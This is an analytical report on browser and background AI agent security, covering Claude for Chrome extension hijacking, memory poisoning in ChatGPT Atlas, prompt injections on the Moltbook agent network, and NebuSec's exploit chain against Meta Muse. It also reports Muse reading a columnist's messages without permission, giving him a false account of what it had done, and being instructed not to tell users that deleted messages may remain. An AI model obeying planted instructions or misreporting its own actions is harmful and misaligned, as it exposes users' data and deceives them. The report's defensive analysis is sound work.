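The list of nine tasks came from Anthropic's response to an earlier flaw, ClaudeBleed, which LayerX disclosed in April. ClaudeBleed let another extension give Claude any instructions it chose, so in May Anthropic limited outside requests to the listed tasks. This was a real improvement, but Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) reports the researchers' objection that the fix did not restrict who could make those requests.

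In the default mode, "Ask before acting", Claude still showed an approval prompt before it read anything. A prompt about Gmail is also easier to recognise as wrong when the user has asked for nothing than when it appears in the middle of a long task. With "Act without asking" on, the task ran immediately. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 with the prompts off. People who turn on this setting presumably mean to skip approval for their own requests, but it also removed approval for requests that came from someone else.

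Manifold reported the problem on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day, then closed it because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". The Hacker News found the flaw still present in the 7 July version, and there was no patch as of 14 July. Anthropic had also closed a second report from Manifold, about a way to start Claude with its approval prompts off. Outsiders would need to find another flaw before they could use that weakness, and Anthropic argued that the extension used the option only for tasks the user had already chosen to run unattended.

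Anthropic has since renamed the modes. "Ask before acting" is now "Manually approve", according to Hexnode, which sells device-management software. The new name does not change who can start a task. In September, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* that malicious extensions could manipulate Claude's agent as well as those in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon.

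These attacks require the victim to have a malicious extension installed, which is much harder to arrange than getting an agent to read a public comment. For someone whose agent mainly reads feeds, planted text is probably the more common danger, but an agent that runs without approval prompts is exposed to both.

### Instructions that wait in memory

On 27 October 2025, less than a week after Atlas launched, LayerX reported an attack that, unlike those described above, could do its damage in a later session. An attacker could use the victim's logged-in ChatGPT session to add malicious instructions to ChatGPT's memory. LayerX classed this as cross-site request forgery, an old type of attack in which one website makes the browser send a request to another under the user's login.

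When the user next asks ChatGPT for help with something legitimate, the contaminated notes become part of the model's input. This happens even if the user visits nothing malicious in that session, and starting a new conversation doesn't remove the notes. LayerX warned that the attack could give an attacker control of the user's account, browser, code or other systems. It worked in any browser, but LayerX considered it especially dangerous in Atlas, where users were logged in to ChatGPT by default.

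In the experiments on OpenClaw, agents kept false material only after the user asked them to save something, but here the attacker could write to memory without any such request. LayerX reported the flaw to OpenAI and withheld the technical details, which was responsible but makes the more dramatic warnings hard for outsiders to assess.

Ordinary reading can also contaminate an agent's memory, since stored notes tend to lose their source. The University of Washington's account gives the example of a Reddit page containing an instruction to post the user's bank number on the next visit. An agent might resist the instruction at the time but follow it later from memory. As well as checking incoming pages, the agent therefore needs to record where each note came from and keep treating notes from strangers' pages as untrusted.

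### Why the companies released them anyway

OpenAI argued that several imperfect defences together could make the risk of using Atlas acceptable. In *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*, Nolan (2025) reported that Stuckey, the company's security chief, described its measures at the launch. They included a rapid response to new attacks, a logged-out mode in which the agent works without the user's accounts, and Watch Mode, which requires the user to watch the agent on sensitive sites.

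In December 2025 OpenAI explained how it was continuing to harden Atlas. It said that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025), and conceded that agent mode "expands the security threat surface".

The comparison with scams is a fair argument for releasing these agents, since people reasonably keep using email even though criminals use it too. But a scam has to fool each person separately, and people fall for different things, whereas millions of users may run the same model. An attack that works on one user's agent therefore has a good chance of working on many others until the vendor responds.

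Anthropic started more cautiously, releasing Claude for Chrome in August 2025 as a preview for a limited group. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* quotes its reasoning: "We view browser-using AI as inevitable." Anthropic argued that so much work happens in browsers that an agent able to see and click there would be substantially more useful. It also publishes measured attack success rates and asks users to report suspicious behaviour so that it can catch new attacks.

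*Piloting Claude for Chrome* (Willison, 2025) credited Anthropic with devoting most of its announcement to the security risks. But two days earlier, Willison had written that he expected the idea of an agentic browser extension to be "fatally flawed" and impossible to build safely. By July 2026, Claude for Chrome was open to every paying subscriber, though Anthropic still called it a beta.

Real use and outside testing reveal attacks that a company would not find alone. This is a better argument for releasing browser agents gradually than their inevitability, which does not show that any particular agent is ready. But it only holds if the company acts on what it learns. OpenAI's record looks somewhat better than Anthropic's, since it fixed BioShocking in Atlas and acknowledged Zenity's findings as a real risk. Anthropic closed the reports from Zenity and Manifold while the attacks still worked,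 and its patch for BioShocking failed. Anthropic may still have used the reports to train its models, but users can't easily tell, because training would not show up as a patch.

Along with its concessions, OpenAI warned users against giving agents broad instructions, such as to handle their email and do whatever is needed. Zenity Labs recounts the company's reasoning that such instructions leave more room for malicious content to steer the agent. The advice is sensible but hard to follow with a background agent. People set one up so that they don't have to spell out each task, and an agent that checks an inbox every half hour has to decide for itself what needs doing.

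## OpenClaw agents reading the Moltbook feed on a schedule

In early 2026, many OpenClaw agents began reading strangers' posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They did this on a timer, whereas the browser agents in the previous cases read planted text because a user had just asked them for something.

OpenClaw runs on its owner's computer or server. Its central program, the gateway, connects a language model to chat apps, browser sessions and cloud services. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the agent's memory files hold information about the owner, rules for its behaviour and the heartbeat checklist, and that the owner can edit them too. According to *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), the agent can directly access the file system, the command line, APIs and logged-in web sessions. An agent with this access has every part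 of the lethal trifecta once it reads a public feed.

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026. It resembles Reddit, but only AI agents are meant to post, comment and vote, while people watch. Within days it listed about 1.5 million registered agents. Its founder said that AI had written all of the site's code.

### A file that agents fetched and followed

To join, an agent installed a skill, an add-on containing instructions and sometimes code. The Moltbook skill had the agent add the site to its heartbeat checklist. In the January version, which Willison quoted, the agent fetched a file from moltbook.com once four hours had passed since its last visit and followed whatever instructions it contained. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes a later version that suggested an interval of 30 minutes. By then the file had agents check their direct messages on every visit,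 look at the feed every few hours and post when they had something to share.

OpenClaw agents can use Moltbook on a schedule without anyone present. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes a week in which researchers ran their own OpenClaw agents on the site with a 20-minute timer. Each agent ran about 400 sessions and began every one by checking notifications and replying to comments.

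This arrangement created three risks, and a defence against one may not stop the others. Anyone with an account could post hostile text for visiting agents to read. The site's operator could change the file that agents fetched and followed. An ordinary security failure at Moltbook could expose its users' data or let an intruder alter what the agents read.

Willison singled out the file, writing that users had better hope the site's owner never turned on them or let an intruder in. Training against prompt injection would help little here because it teaches a model to distrust instructions from strangers, and the agent's owner has told it to obey the file.

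*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.3 million posts from Moltbook's first six weeks and found that such checklists strongly affect what agents do. Agents ignored gentle guidance, such as advice to stay on topic, until it became an explicit step in the checklist. Whoever edits the file could therefore change what many agents do within hours. There is no known case of anyone adding harmful steps to it. An owner could reduce the risk by keeping a fixed copy and reading each new version before the agent uses it, though hostile posts would still reach the agent.

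### The exposed database

On 31 January researchers at the security company Wiz told Moltbook that its database lacked the rules that should have limited what each visitor could see and change. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that they found the problem within minutes while browsing the site as normal users. The database exposed:

- About 1.5 million authentication tokens for agents' accounts. Anyone holding a token could post and send messages on Moltbook as that agent.
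- About 35,000 email addresses.
- 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some contained credentials for other services, including OpenAI keys in plain text.

The breakdown of the email addresses doesn't quite match the total. One table held records for more than 17,000 owners, and another held 29,631 addresses of people who had signed up for a planned developer product. Together the tables would hold more than 46,000 addresses, unless they overlapped or some owners' records had no address.

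The agents' tokens worked only on Moltbook, so they did not give access to the owners' computers or inboxes. The OpenAI keys in the private messages posed a different risk because Moltbook could not cancel them.

Wiz could also edit existing posts, and confirmed this by changing one. An intruder could have used the same database error to put a prompt injection into a popular post. Thousands of agents would then have read it on their next visit, under an account that looked familiar.

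Wiz reported the exposure at 22:06 UTC, and Moltbook closed the last gap at 01:00. The fixes took four rounds because the Wiz researchers kept finding more that was exposed. Wiz says it has deleted the data its researchers accessed. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same flaw independently, so others may have too, but Wiz does not report any theft. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the site went offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's token, which would have made any stolen tokens useless.

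### How many posts were hostile

Several teams collected Moltbook's public posts and counted the hostile ones. Riegler and Gautam (2026), of the Norwegian institute Simula, published the first count in *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*. Two larger studies followed, *Agents in the Wild* by Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) and *When Agents Talk* by 10a Labs (2026).

| Study | Sample | Method | Result |
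|---|---|---|---|
| Riegler and Gautam | 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments, 28–31 January | Not explained in detail | 506 posts with prompt injections (2.6% of posts) |
| Zhang, Mei and colleagues | 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments, 28 January–5 February | Matching text patterns | 15,915 attacks of all kinds, 3.7% of them prompt injections |
| *When Agents Talk* | 228,684 posts, 28 January–13 February | Sorting by a language model, then expert review of posts it marked as malicious | 3,378 malicious posts (1.48%), including scams and credential theft |

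The 3.7% in the second row is a share of attacks. It comes to about 590 items, or roughly 0.1% of all posts and comments. But Zhang, Mei and colleagues put commands aimed at Moltbook's programming interface in a separate category, which made up 61.5% of the attacks, while Riegler and Gautam counted posts with such commands as prompt injections. Together, the two categories make up about 2.1% of posts and comments, which is close to Riegler and Gautam's figure.

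Higher figures have also circulated. 10a Labs classified 18.28% of posts as harmful, but most of these were insults or manipulative rhetoric, and it warns that it may have overcounted manipulation. A self-published analysis, *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, puts injections at 10.07% of items. An estimate of 1% to 3% seems safer for the first weeks.

A few accounts posted much of the hostile text. On 31 January two accounts, probably controlled by one person, published 7,179 posts in two campaigns, including almost 5,000 in a single minute. *When Agents Talk* reports that the 1,884 posts in one campaign carried a prompt injection meant to collect votes and followers. Because hostile posts could come in bursts like this, their average share of the feed is a poor guide to what any one agent read. An agent that fetched the newest posts during a burst might have seen nothing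 else, while one that fetched posts an hour later might have missed the burst.

### What the agents did

All these counts are of attempts. Riegler and Gautam call the manipulation techniques effective, but their data show only that people posted the text and that some of it got votes. Wiz found only about 17,000 owners behind the 1.5 million registered agents, and no limit on how many a person could register. The agents therefore seem unlikely to be a dormant botnet (a network of machines that an attacker could activate), though Riegler and Gautam suggest they could be.

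Zhang, Mei and colleagues classified 4.9% of agents' replies to attacks as compliant and 7.5% as defensive, such as warnings to others. Another 17% discussed the attack as a philosophical idea. A compliant reply is worrying, but it does not show that the agent did anything on its owner's computer.

Zenity Labs has better evidence of agents acting on what they read. Its researchers published posts linking to a harmless page they controlled. In under a week, the page received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 internet addresses in more than 70 countries. The researchers treat each address as one agent, which is a rough approximation. Following a link is also fairly normal behaviour for an agent, and the page recorded only connection data. But a request to an outside server is one way data can leak, and these agents made such requests because of a stranger's post.

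In Zenity's laboratory tests, agents running OpenAI and Anthropic models largely ignored simple prompt injections. Thousands of attempts to extract a secret from an OpenClaw agent by email also failed.

Zerhoudi and colleagues documented access keys and login tokens exposed on Moltbook, and Zhang, Mei and colleagues found 572 pieces of text there that matched the format of an access key. Some of those 572 may have been fake or expired. It is also unclear whether attacks caused the leaks, because an agent could have included a key while describing its own set-up.

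OpenClaw users also faced malware, which came through skills rather than Moltbook's feed. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenSourceMalware had found 14 fake skills on ClawHub, a site for sharing skills. The fake skills posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and infected computers.

The studies do not establish that any Moltbook post got an agent to hand over its owner's files, email or money. OpenClaw's access makes this possible, and 10a Labs found posts meant to obtain credentials or get agents to run commands on their owners' machines. But 10a Labs did not try to measure whether any agent complied.

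### How much of the activity people directed

Wiz concluded that Moltbook was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The database listed about 88 agents for every owner, and the site had no way to check whether an AI had written a post. In Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook*, a researcher describes joining the site by posing as a bot and finding mostly spam and scams. An owner could also dictate a post word for word to a real agent.

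Li tried to measure human influence from the timing of posts. An agent on a heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person may prompt it at any time. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts, $\sigma$, by their mean, $\mu$, to get the coefficient of variation:

$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

An account that posted exactly every four hours would score 0. Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced. The rest were ambiguous. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand after the shutdown, which provided a check on this classification. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, which suggests that people were paying close attention to them.

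However, an unattended agent can also post irregularly, especially if it is told to post whenever it has something to share. A person can also schedule spam at regular intervals. Li found no significant relationship between an account's timing and either promotional language or the characteristics of its owner's account. The 54.8% therefore measures irregular timing, which is probably not a reliable sign that a person was behind an account's posts.

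The evidence of human direction is stronger for the posts that made Moltbook famous, in which agents seemed to found a religion or declare hostility to humanity. Li examined six such phenomena and traced none to a clearly autonomous account. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler says of the most prolific manipulators, "They were instructed to have this behaviour."

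All of this undercuts the idea of a spontaneous AI society, but it does less to ease security concerns. A prompt injection works the same way whether a person or an agent wrote it, and an agent whose owner dictates its posts may still read the feed unattended. Human direction suggests, however, that fewer agents were reading unattended than the site's membership figures implied.

### OpenClaw's defaults and warnings

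By August 2026, OpenClaw's *Security* described conservative defaults. On an ordinary installation, the gateway accepts connections only from the same computer. Most chat channels send an unknown person a pairing code instead of passing their message to the agent, and group chats work only if the owner has allowed them. Some installations, including the project's ready-made container images, are more open. OpenClaw also has an audit command that looks for risky combinations of settings, such as an open group chat with access to powerful tools, and can correct some of them.

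These defaults limit who can message the agent, but they do little about text the agent collects itself, since a Moltbook post reaches it without a pairing code.

OpenClaw's maintainers warn users that prompt injection remains unsolved across the industry. They list it among issues that are "not vulnerabilities by design", unless the attack also gets past a policy, a login check or a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running code). This is consistent, because no patch to OpenClaw can make a language model immune, but it leaves owners to work out what their agent can safely access.

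OpenClaw 2.0 followed at the end of August. *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a rebuilt browser app and cloud sessions that users can share. The release also added a credential store and a sandbox for untrusted code. However, *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (ClawBeat, 2026), a summary of an article in The Register, reports that the store keeps credentials unencrypted on disk and that the sandbox is off by default. As with the 1Password settings in Comet, many users will probably never turn the sandbox on.

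Trail of Bits, which had audited Comet, also audited OpenClaw. It confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of high severity and none critical, and the maintainers fixed all those that needed action, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). One lesson especially relevant to background agents is that when an owner withdraws a permission, the software must apply the change to tasks already running. Otherwise the agent may keep using access that its owner thinks is gone.

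OpenClaw is still in active development, and its October release, *v2026.10.1*, added full backups and other features. In early February, Moltbook added a test to keep people from posting as agents, although people could still get past it. Moltbook also began limiting how often accounts could post and suspending those that repeated themselves. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo et al., 2026, revised in October) analyses more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. That is far fewer agents than the 1.5 million Moltbook listed in January, but still a large audience for a hostile post.

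## Meta Muse and the web page that reached its stored credentials

OpenClaw lets its owner decide how far to isolate the agent, and its sandbox is off by default. Meta made that decision for users of Muse, the personal agent it launched on 8 September 2026. Muse runs on Meta's servers, works through the accounts a user connects, can buy things for them and carries out scheduled tasks in the background. About ten weeks after the launch, the security firm NebuSec used one malicious web page to extract a user's conversations from Muse and then reach the store that holds the user's credentials.

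Muse already had most of the protections that researchers had recommended after earlier attacks, including isolation, hidden credentials and a check on outgoing data. The demonstration is therefore more informative about the limits of those protections than another attack on an unprotected agent would be.

### A separate computer for each user

*How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), published on launch day, describes the design. Sheasha, a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, writes that staff had used Muse since early 2026. They had given it their inboxes, calendars and a command line and let it run unattended, which "didn't always work out as planned". Meta trained the model to be aware of prompt injection, but also "designed the system to assume the agent may be under attack". David C of the National Cyber Security Centre had recommended starting from much the same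 assumption.

The outermost barrier is a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer that shares a physical server with others. Each user has their own, which holds their data, the credentials for their connected services and the agent's browser. This separation should keep an attack on one user from spreading to other users or to Meta's internal systems. A web page that attacks the browser reaches the cloud machine rather than the user's laptop.

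Inside the virtual machine, Meta put a second barrier around the agent, a container it calls the runtime cell. The cell holds the agent's main program, the user's workspace and every tool the agent runs. It has its own files and network connection, but it shares the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls what each program may touch, with the rest of the machine. Because Meta expects the cell to handle untrusted material, it restricts what programs there can do through the kernel. A program with administrator rights in the cell has only ordinary rights outside it. The barrier is meant to stop a hijacked agent from tampering with the software that supervises it.

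The credentials are kept outside the cell, and Sheasha says the agent never sees the real ones. Like 1Password's arrangement for Claude, this limits theft but does much less to prevent misuse, because a hijacked agent can still act through the connected services.

Also outside the cell, a group of models checks the main model's inputs and outputs, partly to catch prompt injections. In Zenity's terms, this is a soft boundary because it depends on a model recognising an attack.

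### What Sentinel checks

Sentinel, the component that should limit misuse, controls Muse's access to the internet and connected services. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse can suggest an action, but Sentinel decides whether to allow it, block it or send it to the user for approval. SiliconANGLE adds that Sentinel first looks for an existing policy that authorises the action and asks the user only if it finds none. Sheasha says the agent cannot override Sentinel.

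Sentinel addresses the agent's ability to send data out, which Willison thought was the easiest part of the lethal trifecta to restrict. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode does this by disabling some of the agent's functions. Meta tried to keep the functions and check each use of them, which is more convenient for the user but much harder to get right. An agent that shops, answers email and browses has to send out a lot of data, and Sentinel must distinguish the legitimate traffic from the rest. People will probably start approving requests without reading them if Sentinel asks too often, but data can leave unnoticed if it asks too rarely.

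A single permitted transfer can also be very large. In *I asked Meta's Muse for its filesystem*, James (2026) describes having Muse archive every file it could see and send the archive to his Google Drive. The archive was 6.8 gigabytes once unpacked and appeared to include Muse's internal documentation, its memory files and the agent's logs. James requested the transfer to his own account, so it was not an attack, but it suggests that the agent's memories are stored inside the cell, where anything that takes control of the cell could reach them.

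### What Meta pays researchers to find

Meta opened its previously private bug bounty to everyone on launch day. The programme pays outsiders up to $300,000 for a valid report of a security flaw, and up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user.

The second figure is more unusual. OpenClaw's maintainers do not count prompt injection as a vulnerability unless it also bypasses another control, and Anthropic's disclosure programme rejected Zenity's report of account takeovers. Meta offers a six-figure maximum for what seems to be the same kind of finding. That gives researchers a reason to bring attacks to Meta first, although Meta could pay much less than the maximum and a criminal might make more from a rich victim's inbox.

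Meta offers its top bounty for an escape from the virtual machine, according to its bounty page as reported by Koebler (2026) in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*. The most serious category is an escape that reaches Meta's production services or internal networks. Paying more than twice as much for an escape as for an injection makes sense, because an injection can be a disaster for the one user it affects, while an escape could expose everyone whose machine shares the server.

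Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* acknowledged that Muse Spark, like many competing models, was "susceptible to emerging risk factors related to adaptive jailbreak and prompt injection attacks". In an adaptive attack, the attacker sees what failed and changes the text accordingly. This susceptibility explains why Meta built barriers that would still work if the model were fooled. Muse Spark was the model behind Meta's general assistant, and the report predates the Muse agent, so it does not measure how often an injection works on Muse.

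### Repairs before and after the launch

Engineers were still strengthening the outermost barrier when Muse went on sale. Koebler obtained an internal post in which Meta executives described "a sudden spike in reported KVM escapes". KVM is the part of Linux that runs the virtual machines. Engineers began hardening the barrier on 27 August, less than two weeks before the launch, and the work took what the executives called a "handful of weeks and weekends". They reduced what the agents could reach and limited which network addresses the agents could contact. The problem was serious enough to reach Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive.

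According to a Meta source and internal documents, at least one of the flaws could have let an ordinary Muse user access sensitive internal databases. The source complained of "half-baked protections being rushed out to enable the launch" and said that many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. One anonymous employee's account of colleagues' opinions is weak evidence for that prediction, though the internal post is better evidence that the problem existed. Koebler notes that a security push before a major launch is not necessarily unusual. Meta's spokesperson said the company was proud of its work to make Muse "safe, secure and private".

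More flaws came to light after the launch. Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026) describes one that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine. An outside researcher reported it through the bounty programme, which was producing the kind of report Meta wanted within three weeks of opening to the public.

Another September flaw, in Muse's Mac app, let malware already on a user's Mac hijack the assistant. Such malware is a serious problem even without Muse, since it can often read files and steal session cookies directly. By contrast, an attack through malicious page text requires no foothold on the victim's computer, only an agent that reads the page. Barriers around a cloud machine can contain an attack that arrives through a web page, but they do little about a command that seems to come from the user's own Mac.

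### What NebuSec demonstrated

NebuSec published its research on 20 November. The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) describes a two-stage attack. Both stages start from a malicious page that the agent opened.

In the first stage, the researchers sent the user's conversation history and stored memories to an outside server, and they could also alter both. Muse showed no approval prompt, so a real user would have had no reason to suspect anything.

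In the second, they took full control of the user's cloud machine. This gave them access to the credential store, the saved files and Sentinel itself, all of which Meta's design keeps away from the agent. The store holds passwords and tokens for the connected accounts, so an attacker could have accessed those accounts from another computer until the user changed the passwords and revoked the tokens at each service.

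Changes to the agent's memory could also have outlasted the break-in, because fixing the software would not correct a false note about a payee or a preferred shop. Someone would have to find and correct the note, or restore the memory from a copy made before the attack.

The researchers demonstrated the attack in a laboratory, within one user's virtual machine, and did not enter other users' machines or the host server. NebuSec says it reported the flaws to Muse's team and that the team fixed all of them before publication. According to The Hacker News, Meta had not confirmed the fixes or commented on the research by 21 November. Cornelißen (2026), in *Meta Muse*, noted the next day that there was still no public confirmation.

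Cornelißen relays NebuSec's assurance that the research affected no real users, but The Hacker News points out that NebuSec does not say whether anyone's data was accessed before the fixes. Both can be true, because NebuSec knows whom it attacked but probably cannot tell whether somebody else had found the same flaws. Meta's silence matters partly because Meta is in a better position to check.

### Why this was mostly not prompt injection

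In NebuSec's demonstration, the page exploited a flaw in Muse's built-in browser, which let the researchers run their own code inside the cell. Cornelißen says the way in was the browser, not a prompt. The later steps relied on weaknesses in Sentinel and the Linux kernel, which, like the browser flaw, were ordinary software failures. The attacks on Comet and Claude for Chrome also used a page or an email and led to the loss of private data, but in those cases planted text led the model to misuse tools it was allowed to use.

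Prompt injection could matter only in the first step, getting Muse to open and process the page. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ больше нельзя верить* ("AI can no longer be trusted"), says the researchers got the agent to do this, which could mean they planted text or simply typed a request in their own test account. The reports do not describe an injection, so the case is not evidence that Muse's model is easy to fool. It is also unclear whether this was a zero-click attack, though the visits Zenity Labs recorded from Moltbook suggest that some agents will open a stranger's link during normal work.

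The difference affects which defences help. Training a model to ignore planted instructions does not stop an attacker who is already running code beside it, because that code can act without the model. The models that check Muse's input and output for injections would probably have found little to flag either.

Software flaws are also more dependable for the attacker than prompt injection, which may fail many times before it succeeds. Antipov reports that NebuSec's exploits for the Linux kernel worked more than 99.9% of the time in tests. With a dependable exploit, one visit to a malicious page may be enough, and the same exploit would probably work against every user whose machine runs the same software.

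But once engineers fix the faulty code, that attack stops working, whatever text the page contains. Training a model against one injection doesn't guarantee that it will resist a reworded version. NebuSec's findings were therefore easier to fix than most of the injections described so far, though more severe. More flaws will surely turn up, since browsers and kernels are large programs that constantly need security updates. Cornelißen concludes that developers must patch every tool an agent uses to open pages, documents or emails as promptly as they would a normal browser, including tools that seem to do only minor jobs.

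A web page can also compromise an out-of-date browser when a person is using it, but people generally choose which pages they open. An agent may open many more pages when nobody is watching, with the user's conversations stored next to the browser.

### What the isolation achieved

The researchers gained complete control of one virtual machine but went no further, which was the outcome Meta most needed from keeping the machines separate. Antipov says they could not leave it, while The Hacker News says only that they did not. The second wording is safer because the demonstration does not show how strong the barrier around the machine is. Around the launch, Meta's engineers hurried to fix flaws in that barrier, at least one of which might have let an attacker through.

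Compromising the browser gave the attacker the conversations and memories, but reaching the credentials also required a kernel flaw. Without the cell, the browser flaw alone might have exposed everything. The cell made the attack harder without preventing it, which is useful against opportunists but less reassuring against a capable team. NebuSec built its kernel exploits with its own automated tool, so the extra effort required may also be shrinking.

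Sentinel did worse, because its main job was to stop private data from leaving without permission, and in the first stage the data left without a prompt. The Hacker News reports NebuSec's view that each of Muse's controls worked as designed. That seems too generous to Sentinel, unless it means only that the design was sound and the implementation was flawed. The distinction hardly matters to the user, whose conversations would be on a stranger's server either way.

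The deeper weakness was that the inner barriers depended on the same kernel. Suppose that two barriers each fail in one attack out of a hundred. If the failures are independent, both fail in only one attack out of ten thousand:

$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$$

If one flaw defeats both barriers, they fail together in one attack out of a hundred, and the second adds nothing. Muse was closer to this case once the attacker had reached the kernel. The credential store and Sentinel were separate from the agent but on the same virtual machine, so an attacker who controlled that machine could defeat both. Cornelißen argues that a check outside the machine would be harder to get around. Adding one looks like the most valuable change Meta could make, because an attacker who controlled the virtual machine would still have to get data past that check.

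Cornelißen also advises developers who keep credentials on the agent's machine to make them expire quickly, carry few permissions and cover only the accounts the agent needs. A thief can do far less with a token that permits reading one calendar for an hour than with a lasting password. Users can follow part of this advice by connecting fewer accounts, though an agent that manages someone's email needs access to the inbox.

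Conversations and memories are harder to protect this way, because the agent needs them to do its work. Meta could keep most of them outside the cell and provide only what each task requires, so that a compromised cell would contain a few notes rather than the whole history. However, the agent would sometimes lack a useful detail or have to ask for it.

Isolation also does not protect the user's data from Meta. According to SiliconANGLE, David Singleton, a vice president of engineering at Meta, acknowledged that the company could technically look inside a user's machine, although its policies forbid this. Axios reported at launch that Meta was working on a confidential version, due by the end of 2026, that would prevent the company from seeing what happens in the user's workspace. That version would protect users from Meta's staff, but probably not from an attack like NebuSec's, which took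 place inside the workspace, where the agent has to be able to read the data. It also would not limit what Muse takes in during normal use, such as the Signal messages that Antipov says Muse could reach through Android notifications.

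## Private messages and friends' data in Meta Muse

When someone connects Muse to their accounts, they also give it access to what other people have written to them. Even without an attack, Muse can expose this material through the way it normally stores, analyses and shares what it reads.

### A friend's post inside Muse

Suppose Maya writes in a friends-only Facebook post that she is leaving her job because of an illness. Her friend Tom has asked Muse to keep up with his friends' news. Sheasha writes that Meta built connectors for Facebook and Instagram, so Muse might read the post through the Facebook connector. It might also read the post through its own browser if Tom logs in to Facebook there.

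The text first arrives on Tom's virtual machine, which Sheasha calls the "system of record" for everything a user puts into Muse. Muse then sends what Sheasha describes as limited data out of the machine for inference (running the model to get a response) and telemetry (technical reports on how the software is working). However limited it is, this data has to include Maya's post, because the model can't summarise text it hasn't received.

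Tom's settings partly determine what Meta may do with the post after that. Axios reported at launch that, by default, Meta can use the queries people send to its models, though users can turn this off. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta's Muse AI surprises users — but not in a good way*, which links to Meta's help pages, says that Meta trains its models on people's interactions with Muse unless they change the setting. Paul Walsh, a security specialist and fierce critic of the product, says in *Meta's Muse AI agent is a commercial surveillance network* (2026) that Meta collects conversations, the agent's actions and exchanges between software components, and that Meta promises to remove identifying information before training. A record of Muse reading Tom's feed would probably contain some of the feed, including Maya's post.

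Removing Maya's name may not hide who she is. If she mentioned her employer, her town and her illness, many people who know her could recognise her. Maya also cannot see or change the setting, because it belongs to Tom.

Meta's policies forbid its staff from looking inside Tom's machine, but Walsh alleges that the company used human contractors without disclosing it. If those contractors reviewed users' conversations, they may have read posts like Maya's.

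Muse also keeps notes on what it learns. In the TIME article *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You*, Booth (2026) reviewed the agent's internal instructions and found that it maps users and their contacts and shares anonymised insights across its system. Muse might therefore share something it learned from Maya's post beyond Tom's machine, without her name attached.

All this data is hard to delete. According to Walsh's summary of the TIME investigation, asking Muse to forget something doesn't necessarily erase the messages it came from, and Muse's instructions discourage it from telling users that those messages may remain accessible. Tom could ask Muse to forget Maya's illness and wrongly believe that no trace of it remained. Maya can delete her original post, but that probably wouldn't remove the text from Tom's machine or the note from Muse's memory. If Meta has trained a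 model on the text, deleting the training record would not remove the text's influence on that model.

### The columnist who declined access

Tom chose to let Muse read his feed, but Jason Aten, a columnist at Inc., says Muse read his text messages even though he had chosen not to allow it.

TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer's private messages without permission* relays the account that the writer, Aten, gave in September 2026. Aten was discussing the new iPhones with his podcast co-host, Stephen Robles. Moments later, Muse sent a notification suggesting that he turn the conversation into a column and offering to do the research. It also mentioned a message from his editor, who wanted a column by Monday. Aten had not asked for any of this. "I never gave it permission to read my messages," he wrote, adding that he remembered explicitly declining. When he questioned Muse, it gave him a false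 account of what it had done.

Meta disputes his version. According to Walsh, the company says the Messages integration works only if the user turns it on and grants Full Disk Access, a Mac setting that lets an app read other apps' files, including stored conversations.

How Muse accessed Aten's messages is not settled, but it may have read them through notifications. ClawBeat's *Meta’s New Muse AI Agent May Be the Creepiest Ever Released* (2026), a summary of a Futurism article, says Muse seemed to have read the messages by monitoring notifications, and Meta's David Singleton later tried to clarify how this scanning works. Antipov described the same route to Signal messages on Android. If so, Aten and Meta could both be right, because the Messages integration would have been off, as Meta's rules require, while Muse read the same text through a different permission.

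Notifications mostly show incoming messages, so on this explanation Muse would have read mainly what other people had written to Aten. It would not explain how Muse could get old conversations. AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026) alleges that Muse uploaded past and present messages to its cloud, and Walsh says that it synchronised Aten's correspondence. If those accounts are accurate, Muse probably had access to the stored conversations. This could happen if a user grants Full Disk Access for another purpose, such as finding documents, and separately declines the Messages integration. The Mac would then allow Muse to read the messages, and only Muse's own software could prevent it from doing so.

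Either way, refusing one permission did not have the effect Aten reasonably expected. Someone who declines to share their messages doesn't want Muse to read them, whatever the source. To respect that choice, Muse would have to apply it to notifications, files and screenshots as well as to the Messages integration.

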